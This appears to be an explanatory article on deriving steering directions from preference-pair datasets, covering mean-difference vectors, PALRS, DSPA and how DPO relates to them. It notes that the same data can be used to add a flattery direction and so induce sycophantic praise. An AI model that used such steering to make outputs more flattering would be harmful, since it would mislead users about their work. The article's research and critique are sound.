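# Preference datasets as a source of directions for steering and erasing model behaviour

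## Preference pairs, activations and directions

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two answers and a label that marks one as better. Developers collect these datasets to train models towards the better answers, but the same texts can also be used without training. Anyone who can record a model's internal numbers can run it on the better answers and the worse ones, then calculate the average difference between the two sets of numbers. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding it while the model runs can induce a behaviour, and removing it can suppress that behaviour.

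### A pair about flattery

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an invented example, someone pastes in an ordinary poem and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One answer reads: "Not yet. The rhythm breaks in the third line, and the ending repeats the opening. Keep the frozen tap." The other reads: "This is breathtaking. You have a rare gift, and any editor would be lucky to print it." A labeller who wants honest feedback marks the blunt answer as chosen and the gushing one as rejected.

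The gushing answer is flattery in the narrow sense of exaggerated praise for a user's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates this from another kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct position to agree with the user. The second kind doesn't apply here because the poet stated no opinion.

"Chosen" means only that an answer was ranked above the other one in its pair. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. The labeller may be a paid annotator, a user picking between two replies, or another language model. According to Lambert, a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's label costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and model labels as consistent but with biases that recur across the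 whole dataset. Some tasks need no labeller, because a program can check which answer is right, as with two solutions to a maths problem.

Preference labels contain considerable noise. Annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, according to a figure cited in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026). Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that labellers bring without being instructed to, so a different labeller might well have marked the gushing answer as chosen.

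### What the labels are for

To train on such labels, a developer has to turn "this one won" into a quantity that a computer can optimise. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

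The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward higher by 1 gives about 0.73, and a reward higher by 2 gives about 0.88.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Developers fit it so that the formula gives the chosen answers a high probability of winning, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), uses no separate reward model. Its reward for an answer is the increase in the answer's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant.

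Both routes change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Both also use a label that records which answer was preferred but not why. The blunt answer about the poem, for example, is less flattering than the other answer, but also more specific and more critical.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and in models of this size it contains thousands of numbers.

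Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and adds that update to what was already there:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{update}_\ell(x_\ell, \text{earlier tokens})$$

The running total is called the residual stream. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes it as the accumulated representation of a token, which is its initial vector plus the contributions of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token. This additive design makes intervention easy, because a programmer can add a vector halfway up the stack and every later layer will compute its update from the altered total.

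An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard picture, in which inputs with similar features land near one another, so that inputs about cats form a region, and each point has a position along thousands of directions. An answer of fifty tokens produces fifty points at each layer, and comparing answers requires first reducing these to one, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last.

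### Behaviours as directions: a hypothesis

Some of those directions may correspond to things people have words for. The idea grew out of work on word vectors in 2013, which found that the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

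The strong version of the claim, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is wrong. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and they arrange numbers along a spiral when adding them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful.

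The weak version is that some features are directions. It has plenty of support, including experiments on sentiment, truthfulness and sycophancy, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the exact feature matters. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label) could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%, which showed that the information had been in linear form all along.

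Lee and colleagues point out that a probe can show that a feature is readable from a model's activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that feature to produce its output. They also note that the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, and that no one has yet explained why experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that exaggerated praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement lie along distinct directions, and that each can be increased or reduced without affecting the others. But *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to target sycophantic agreement had captured agreement in general, including correct agreement, so a direction's label may not match its content.

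Ordinary preference pairs, labelled only "better" and "worse", also show a difference in activations. Galatolo and Beloucif ran pairs from three public datasets through Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The chosen and rejected activations mostly overlapped, but their averages differed, even in models that had not yet had any preference training. When the researchers shuffled the labels, this difference disappeared. The average difference is real, but it is rather little help in judging any single answer. A linear probe reached accuracies above 75% on Nectar, one of the three datasets, but stayed near 60% on HH-RLHF, close to the rate at which the annotators agreed among themselves.

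### The mean difference

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one centre from the other. Let $a_i^{+}$ be the activation for the $i$-th text that shows a behaviour and $a_i^{-}$ the activation for the $i$-th text that lacks it, all at the same layer. The two groups of texts form a contrast set, and its mean-difference direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{+} \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{-}$$

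Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and there were two preference pairs about flattery. The rejected answers are the flattering ones, so they serve as the positive examples of flattery.

| | Flattering (rejected) | Plain (chosen) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 6) | (1, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Pair 2 | (6, 4) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Average | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |

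The flattery direction is (3, 4). Subtracting the averages gives the same result as averaging the differences pair by pair, so it doesn't matter which answer is matched with which. Pairing is useful because both sides answer the same prompts, so whatever comes from the prompts' subject matter tends to cancel. The formula also doesn't account for how the activations scatter around their averages. Linear discriminant analysis, the classical method for separating two groups, does account for this and is discussed later.

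Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference to every activation on the minus side leaves a smaller average squared distance to the partners on the plus side than adding any other single vector. The proof concerns distances between activations, and a small distance does not guarantee that the model will write differently. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found cases where a model with such a vector added still wrote text contrary to the behaviour the vector was meant to represent.

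### Reading, adding and projecting out

A direction has three uses. An unlabelled answer gives a new activation, $h = (2, 6)$. The direction (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit vector along it is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Reading measures how far $h$ lies along the direction, using the dot product $h \cdot u$, which here is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Flattering answers average 7 and plain ones average 2, so this answer looks like flattery. Reading does not change the model. Lambert describes work on "persona vectors", which are mean-difference directions for character traits. In that work, the reading at the last token of a prompt, taken before the model began its answer, predicted how strongly a trait would appear in the answer.

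Adding the direction, usually called steering, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation becomes (3.5, 8) and its reading rises to 8.5. With $\alpha = -0.5$, it becomes (0.5, 4) and the reading falls to 3.5. In the persona-vector experiments, larger positive values took a model from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. It is unsettled how far the strength can be increased, and Lambert mentions research in which the effect eventually shrinks as the strength grows.

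Projecting out removes whatever part of $h$ lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

For the example this gives (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has a reading of 0, as does every other activation after projection. Steering shifts all activations by the same amount and so preserves the differences between their readings, whereas projection removes those differences. Projection also moves the plain answers, whose readings had averaged 2, to a value that neither kind of answer had before. La Cava and Tagarelli note that researchers typically add a direction at one layer but project it out at every layer and every token. For their own pairs about maths and code they used only addition. They reasoned that chosen and rejected answers there differ in a few key tokens and that projection would probably disrupt the model.

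### One dataset, two users

One can subtract (3, 4) or project it out to reduce flattery, or add it to increase flattery. Cao and colleagues train a single vector on ordinary preference pairs so that adding it favours one answer and subtracting it favours the opposite. La Cava and Tagarelli needed only 100 pairs from each of two public preference datasets to compute directions that improved models' scores in maths and coding, and their formula would also allow the opposite sign.

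A developer who publishes preference pairs to make models less flattering therefore also publishes data from which others can compute a flattery direction. This makes the data dual-use, since in principle it can help reduce flattery or increase it, though not necessarily with equal ease or effect. The direction may also encode length or tone, and it may work better for inducing a behaviour than for removing one. The question is how much one dataset helps with each use.

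## Computing a direction from preference pairs

Subtracting one average from another takes a single line of code, but anyone working with a real preference dataset first has to choose which pairs to use, what text to show the model, and at which token and layer to read the activations. They then have to choose which of the resulting directions to keep and how strongly to add it. PALRS, the method La Cava and Tagarelli used to turn maths and coding pairs into steering directions, involves all of these choices, and some of the ones they made are open to objection.

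### Choosing the pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli drew 100 pairs at random from a public dataset of maths answers and another 100 from a dataset of programming answers, without filtering by quality or any other score. They chose these subjects because a solution to a maths or programming problem is usually plainly right or wrong, which makes the effect of steering easy to measure. However, in the maths dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4 ranked them, so the "chosen" label records GPT-4's opinion, which may not match whether the answer is correct.

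A narrow dataset has a clear advantage because most of its pairs differ for similar reasons. In a mixed dataset the reasons vary from pair to pair, and averaging tends to cancel them. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) provide some indirect evidence for this in *Towards Spec Learning*, where they condensed 20 preference pairs into a written instruction instead of a direction. On the same maths dataset, a judge model chose the instructed model's answers over the plain model's 78% of the time. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where requests vary widely, the figure was 55%, close to chance. Randomly drawn pairs did better on average than pairs selected for high quality, low quality, or a large or small gap between the two answers. A direction is a cruder summary than a paragraph of instructions, so it is unlikely to handle mixed data better.

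### Running the answers through the model

PALRS runs the model on the answers without the questions, on the grounds that the question would dilute the signal separating chosen from rejected text. But taking the difference between chosen and rejected activations would already cancel much of the question's contribution.

Leaving out the prompt also has a drawback. A direction computed from answers alone can capture how an answer is laid out, how many steps it shows and whether the steps agree with one another, but it can hardly capture whether the answer fits the question. In one of the paper's examples, Mia is 40, Emma is older, their ages are 16 years apart, and the task is to find the average of their ages. The smallest Llama model produced the answer that Mia is 40 and Emma is 16, so the average is 28. Nothing in that answer looks wrong without the question. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free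 Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoided this problem by keeping the prompt in front of each answer.

### Token positions and layers

PALRS records activations at the fixed markers that a chat template places between a user's message and the model's reply, rather than at the answer's own words. These markers are the same in every text, so a difference between chosen and rejected answers cannot come from the token itself. If activations were instead taken at the last token of each answer, and most chosen coding answers ended in a bracket while most rejected ones ended in a sentence of explanation, the difference would largely reflect those endings.

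However, the markers normally follow a user's message, so the answer apparently takes the place of the user's words. The model would then process the answer as something a user wrote, whereas steering later acts on text the model is writing.

Other papers use activations from different tokens. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which studies models that favour their own output when grading, uses the last ten positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses only the token just before the marker that ends the turn. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses no fixed position. It pairs each token's activation on the positive side with the most similar activation on the negative side and takes the difference, so a full stop is likely to be paired with another full stop.

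The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of token. La Cava and Tagarelli considered layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. They argue that early layers mostly handle syntax, and that a vector added at the very end biases word choice without changing the processing that leads to it. In a 32-layer model, this range covers about 19 layers. With five marker positions, that gives about 95 averages on each side, and so about 95 candidate directions.

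The layer where a linear probe reads a property best may not be the best layer for steering it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* chose layer 26 by that criterion. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), however, steering a model's choice between two tasks had its largest effect at an earlier layer than layer 32, where the probe generalised best. The paper selected layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on 150 pairs sampled separately, with an overlap of only two. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Testing on separate pairs and comparing with a random vector both take little effort, and without them it is easy to mistake a layer that did well by chance for one that works.

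### Selecting among the candidates

PALRS needs a rule for picking one of its 95 or so candidates. Let $r_{i,\ell}$ be the mean difference, chosen minus rejected, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and let $\mu_\ell^{+}$ be the average chosen activation at that layer, taken over all the positions. The rule is

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{(i,\ell)} \; r_{i,\ell}\cdot\mu_\ell^{+} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad r_{i,\ell}\cdot\mu_\ell^{+} > 0$$

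The method picks the candidate direction that aligns most strongly with the average activation for chosen answers. This is meant to reinforce features already present in chosen answers without pushing the model into unfamiliar activations.

A weakness of this rule is that it can pass a direction and discard its opposite, even though both separate the answers equally well. In the two poem pairs from earlier, flattering answers averaged (5, 5) and plain ones (2, 1). Someone who wants flattery counts the flattering answers as chosen and gets the direction (3, 4), whose product with (5, 5) is 35, so it passes. Someone who wants plain answers gets (−3, −4), whose product with (2, 1) is −10, so the rule discards it. The rule favours whichever side lies further from zero, which has no necessary connection with what the model will write. With 95 candidates some will usually pass, but the score does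 not use any generated text.

The derivation also contains a slip. La Cava and Tagarelli start from the length of the candidate's projection onto $\mu_\ell^{+}$, which is the product above divided by the length of $\mu_\ell^{+}$, and then drop the division. This makes no difference within one layer, but across layers it gives higher scores to those with longer average activations. With or without the division, the score favours late layers if the differences themselves grow with depth, as Diaconescu found in Llama 3.1 8B, where their length rises from 0.06 at the bottom to 3.92 at layer 30. All ten settings that La Cava and Tagarelli report lie between 72% and 88% of the way up, but an appendix attributes them to a grid search, so it is unclear how much they depended on the formula.

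### Setting the scale

A mean difference has whatever length the data happen to give it, so a strength of 1 means little by itself. PALRS stretches or shrinks the chosen direction until it is as long as the average chosen activation:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\lVert\mu_\ell^{+}\rVert}{\lVert r^{*}\rVert}\, r^{*}$$

In the flattery example, the average flattering activation (5, 5) has length 7.07 and the direction (3, 4) has length 5. Rescaling the direction to length 7.07 gives about (4.24, 5.66). At a strength of 0.2, PALRS adds (0.85, 1.13), which is one fifth as long as the average flattering activation. It adds this vector at one layer, for every token.

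The best strengths ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the model and task. Every model showed signs of oversteering at 1.0, and Mistral and the smallest Llama already did at about 0.4 to 0.6. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a different convention, shrinking its direction from a length of 30.3 to 1. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which trains its vectors by optimisation, tested strengths from −20 to 20 and found the model stable only between −2 and 2. These strengths can be compared only if the lengths of the vectors are also known.

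### How well the maths and coding directions worked

La Cava and Tagarelli tested five models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. Each score is the share of problems solved, either before or after adding the direction for that subject.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
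| Llama 1B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

La Cava and Tagarelli report average gains of about 14% in maths and 22% in coding, relative to each model's starting score. The largest gain, 53% for Mistral in coding, was from a starting score of 0.15. In absolute terms, both average gains are seven percentage points.

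That is a respectable gain for 100 pairs and no training, but the measurement is coarse. The scores come from reduced versions of the benchmarks, designed to estimate the full score with an average error of up to 2%, and La Cava and Tagarelli treat any consistent gain above that as significant. Two of the ten gains are only two points. If a reduced benchmark had 100 questions, a score of 0.75 would have a standard error of about four points. Testing both versions of a model on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

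The bigger problem is that the results come from the best of several random draws of pairs. The appendix lists the random seed, token position, layer and strength that worked best for each model and task, and all ten seeds differ. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest tuning the strength on held-out preference pairs, but they describe no such split for their own results. If they chose the settings by benchmark score, as seems likely, part of the gain is luck that would not recur on new questions. A typical draw of 100 pairs might do noticeably worse.

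Five further benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and pronoun resolution, tested for side effects. Scores changed by less than 1% on average for four of the five models. Llama 3B lost about 3% with the maths direction, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. In the smaller models, the two subjects also interfered with each other. The coding direction lowered Llama 1B's maths score from 0.34 to 0.31, but slightly raised maths scores in the three larger models.

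The paper claims that PALRS beats preference training. DPO normally trains on thousands of pairs, so comparing the two methods on the same 100 pairs would prove little. The revised version therefore also reports results for DPO and a related method, SimPO, trained on 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and uses each method's best score. PALRS matched or beat both on every model. It was also much faster, taking about 25 seconds for the maths direction in Llama 8B, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO, though the 25 seconds presumably exclude the search for good settings.

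Even so, the extra data gave DPO less opportunity to learn than the dataset sizes suggest, because each run made few updates. Each update used a batch of 32, 128 or 256 pairs, depending on the size of the dataset. The paper's settings imply roughly 9 updates with 100 pairs, 16 with 1,000 and 39 with 10,000. In all three runs, the learning rate was still warming up for at least half of the updates. Krishnan and colleagues also count only 2,418 pairs in the maths dataset, so a run on 10,000 maths pairs must have repeated some or taken them from elsewhere.

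*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests DPO more fully, comparing it with a steering baseline that adds dense directions estimated from the same preference pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model marks out of ten, the baseline scored higher than DPO for all three models tested when both methods used 250 pairs. With about 61,000 pairs, DPO scored higher for all three, including 5.52 against 4.48 on Qwen3-8B. Results on AlpacaEval, the paper's other open-ended benchmark, were mixed. PALRS may well be the better choice for someone with 100 pairs and little computing power, but its paper does not show that it beats DPO trained in the usual way.

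### Pairs designed to differ in one property

PALRS computes its direction the same way as contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024 to steer Llama 2. The methods differ only in where their examples come from. PALRS uses general preference data, while Rimsky and colleagues worked mostly with multiple-choice questions, where two texts can be identical except for the option selected. If one option flatters the poet and the other does not, the difference between their activations reflects little besides flattery.

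In a more recent method, the model writes both sides of each pair. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) prompts a model to follow a stated preference and then to avoid it, using questions on many subjects so that no single subject ends up in the vector. The researchers require the answers to come from the model they will steer, reasoning that they need its activations as it writes. PALRS shows that this requirement is a design choice, since a model can also read text that another model wrote. Anyone who can prompt for a behaviour can build such a set without published preference data.

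Designed pairs can still differ in more than one way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* studies choices between immediate and long-term rewards. It has one set of pairs in which the long-term options contain words about time and another in which the difference is only implied. It computes the direction from 300 implicit pairs, because a direction from the explicit pairs would partly encode vocabulary.

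Ordinary preference pairs are not sorted by the reason for the labeller's choice, so averaging over them mixes all those reasons and gives a direction towards whatever the labellers tended to like. To get a direction for flattery, someone would first have to find the pairs in which flattery determined the choice.

### An edit that depends on the prompt

What makes an answer better also depends on the request. Warmth improves a letter of condolence but adds nothing to a proof. A single direction applies the same edit to both. DSPA, the method Wedgwood and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this by choosing the edit separately for each prompt.

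It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Wedgwood and colleagues use one at an early-to-middle layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to edit the answer. From the preference pairs they compute a table $A$ that links the two:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(x_k, y_k^{+}) - \rho_j(x_k, y_k^{-})\big]$$

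Here $g_i(x_k)$ is 1 if prompt $x_k$ activates feature $i$ unusually often and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature $j$ is active. The chosen answer is $y_k^{+}$ and the rejected answer is $y_k^{-}$.

Suppose a feature for exclamatory praise is active on 10% of the tokens in the blunt answer about the poem and on 30% in the gushing one. The difference, chosen minus rejected, is −0.2. A second pair about a poem gives −0.1, and two pairs about tax returns count as zero because they do not activate the poetry feature. The entry linking poetry to praise is the average over the four pairs, (−0.2 − 0.1)/4 = −0.075. If every gate were always 1, every row of the table would be the same and would equal the ordinary mean difference between chosen and rejected answers, measured in features.

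For each new prompt, DSPA adds up the table rows for the prompt's 32 most active features and finds the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. As the model writes, DSPA turns those features down only on tokens where they are already active, and never below zero. Because of that floor, scores changed little at high strengths when the method only turned features down. They fell sharply when it also turned others up, which has no upper limit.

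Compared with the unedited models, DSPA raised MT-Bench scores from 3.91 to 4.39 on Gemma-2-2B, from 4.39 to 5.02 on Gemma-2-9B and from 4.12 to 4.86 on Qwen3-8B. DPO on the full dataset did about as well on the two Gemma models and clearly better on Qwen. On AlpacaEval, DSPA improved two models and slightly worsened Gemma-2-9B, for which a written instruction worked best. A baseline that edits one fixed set of features for every prompt scored below the unedited model on all three models. This supports choosing features by prompt, although the baseline with dense directions, which also ignores the prompt, improved two of the three models.

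Because the features are separate, Wedgwood and colleagues could check what the preference data had led the method to change. They took the 50 features that it would most often turn down in Gemma-2-9B and had a language model sort them into categories. The model put 34 under discourse, meaning language that manages the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only 5 under content. Among 50 random features, it put 15 under discourse and 18 under content. No human checked the labels systematically, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the difference is large. Judge models are sensitive to style, so this difference also makes DSPA's scores harder to interpret. Longer answers do not seem to explain the scores, as DSPA's AlpacaEval answers on the Gemma models were slightly shorter than the originals.

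### A direction for each user

General preference data also mixes the preferences of people who want different things. PRISM, the dataset used in the Delft thesis, records who preferred which answer, and its participants often disagree. Diaconescu took 200 pairs from it, 50 from each of four kinds of prompt, and computed mean differences at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention adds a separate mean-difference vector at each of the seven layers from 16 to 22.

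Diaconescu's thesis treats the direction as a way to steer toxicity, but it is a general preference direction, because the pairs contrast preferred with dispreferred answers, whatever the reason for the preference. To evaluate it on toxicity, Diaconescu used an automatic classifier to score the model's answer and the answer the person had preferred, then measured the gap between the two scores. On 100 prompts, the average gap fell from 0.0215 to 0.0148 at a strength of 0.3 and to 0.0164 at 0.6. Only the result at 0.6 was statistically significant after correction for the number of settings tested. These changes are small on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1, and they were concentrated in sensitive or borderline prompts, where the model had been furthest from people's preferences.

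The steering strength had a sharp upper limit. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model's predictions, was about 8 without steering, 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, by which point the model was repeating itself. Diaconescu suggests that the effect compounds because each new token depends on earlier ones that the vector has already shifted.

To check that the direction was more than noise, the thesis compares it with a random direction and reports a cosine similarity within ±0.03 at every layer. This check does not work because pure noise would usually pass it too. Activations in this model have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction, as Galatolo and Beloucif did for their pairs, is a better test.

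For the personal version, Diaconescu computed separate directions for toxicity, identity-based insults, profanity and threats, each from the pairs whose two answers differed on that score. Each user's direction was a weighted sum of these four. One set of weights came from the toxicity scores of answers the user rated poorly, and another from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 26,762 choices. In the fitted version, positive and negative weights partly cancelled, and the resulting vectors had an average length of 0.059, compared with 1.59 for the general direction. They needed strengths of 3.5 to 15 to have a comparable effect. Rescaling them all to the same length made the results worse, perhaps because a short vector reflected weak evidence about what that user wanted.

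Diaconescu then counted how often steering raised the probability of a user's preferred answer more than that of the other answer. This happened for 59.9% of records with the weights from poorly rated answers, 55.3% with the fitted weights, and 54.3% with the general direction, which ignores who the user is. With 197 records, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the differences between the three are within sampling error, and the general direction's score is hard to distinguish from chance.

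## How preference training and the mean difference use the same pairs

Preference training is closely related to the mean difference, though it takes many updates rather than a single subtraction. In its simplest form, the first update points exactly along the mean-difference direction.

### The first training step

Suppose a developer freezes a language model and trains only a small reward model on top of it. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation $a$, so $r = w \cdot a$, and training can change only the weights $w$. For pair $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the chosen answer's activation minus the rejected answer's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen answer wins with probability $\sigma(w \cdot \delta_i)$. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability:

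$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w\cdot\delta_i)$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, which gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-w\cdot\delta_i)\,\delta_i$$

If $w$ starts at zero, every answer has a reward of zero and every $\sigma$ equals one half, so

$$\nabla L(0) = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i = -\frac{1}{2}\,d$$

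where $d$ is the mean difference, chosen minus rejected. Gradient descent moves against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$, so the first step takes $w$ to $\frac{\eta}{2}d$. Im and Li prove the same result for a classifier that judges answers one at a time instead of in pairs.

In the two pairs about poems, the plain answers are the chosen ones, so the differences are (−3, −5) and (−3, −3), which average (−3, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives $w$ = (−0.15, −0.2). The reward model now scores the plain answer higher by 1.45 in the first pair and 1.05 in the second, for win probabilities of 81% and 74%.

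### Why later steps turn away

The factor $\sigma(-w\cdot\delta_i)$ is the probability that the reward model still assigns to the wrong answer. It weights each pair, so pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. After the first step, the weights in the example are 0.19 and 0.26, and the second step points along (−3, −3.85), slightly closer to the harder pair.

If some $w$ can rank every pair correctly and training continues indefinitely, the direction of $w$ converges to the one that maximizes the smallest reward gap relative to the length of $w$. Here that direction is (−1, −1), which depends only on the second pair. It is about 8 degrees from the mean difference, but the angle can be much larger with thousands of dimensions and varied pairs.

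The same weighting increases the influence of labelling mistakes. A pair that the model ranks as labelled by a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.12, while a pair that it ranks against the label by the same gap gets 0.88. One mislabelled pair can therefore count as much as seven correctly labelled ones. The mean difference weights all pairs equally, which may be an advantage on datasets where annotators often disagree.

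In Im and Li's experiments, the trained classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, so adding it changed activations less. On open-ended questions, the mean difference changed the model's behaviour most for four of seven traits, and the classifier changed it most for the other three. Training the classifier beyond the first step thus brought no consistent benefit.

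### From a linear reward to DPO

Direct preference optimisation has no frozen activations, because it changes the whole model. Its loss for one pair still has the form $-\log \sigma(z)$, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Here $z$ is the gap between the two answers' DPO rewards, each of which is a constant $\beta$ times the rise in the answer's log-probability. At the start neither log-probability has changed, so $z = 0$ and every pair has a weight of one half, just as in the linear case. With ordinary gradient descent, the first change to the model's weights $\theta$ is

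$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_i^{+}) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\pi(y_i^{+})$ and $\pi(y_i^{-})$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, given the prompt. This is also a mean difference, but an average of gradients instead of activations. One consequence is that identical answers cancel in both calculations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) quotes a preference pair in which both answers are the single word "Female", and such a pair adds nothing to either sum.

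After the first step, DPO departs further from the mean difference than the linear reward model does. The weights on the pairs change, and so do the activations and gradients, because each update alters the network that produces them. DPO also does not simply move a model from the rejected answers towards the chosen ones, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that this gap can grow while both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. *DPO-Shift* found that both probabilities fell sharply in practice.

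In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim that DPO amounts to adding nearly the same vector to every activation. They start from the last layer, where the gap in log-probability between two candidate tokens is the dot product of the activation and the difference between the tokens' output embeddings. That difference is a fixed vector, so training on the gap pushes the activation along it.

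Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the vector is fixed only for one pair of tokens. If one pair of answers first diverges at "Not" and "This", and another at "The" and "Wow", the two pairs push in different directions. The identity is also exact only at the token where the answers diverge. Whether pairs share a direction therefore has to be measured, because the algebra alone does not establish it.

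Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and compared the last-layer shift on each held-out prompt with the average shift. The cosine similarities clustered between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions. This result needs replication, because the paper does not give the number of prompts and contains careless errors elsewhere (a broken cross-reference and a wrong author for a well-known benchmark). Even if the result holds, it shows that DPO's shifts resemble one another, but not whether they resemble the mean difference between chosen and rejected activations.

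Jafari and colleagues come closer to testing that. They used a DPO loss to train small adapters, which are added weights whose effect on activations depends on the context. They compared the average change in activations with the mean-difference direction for each of 150 concepts in six models. Agreement was higher for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for developing a discourse or framing an argument. Low agreement does not rule out some other fixed direction, as they note, but it shows that the mean difference is not always a good stand-in for preference training.

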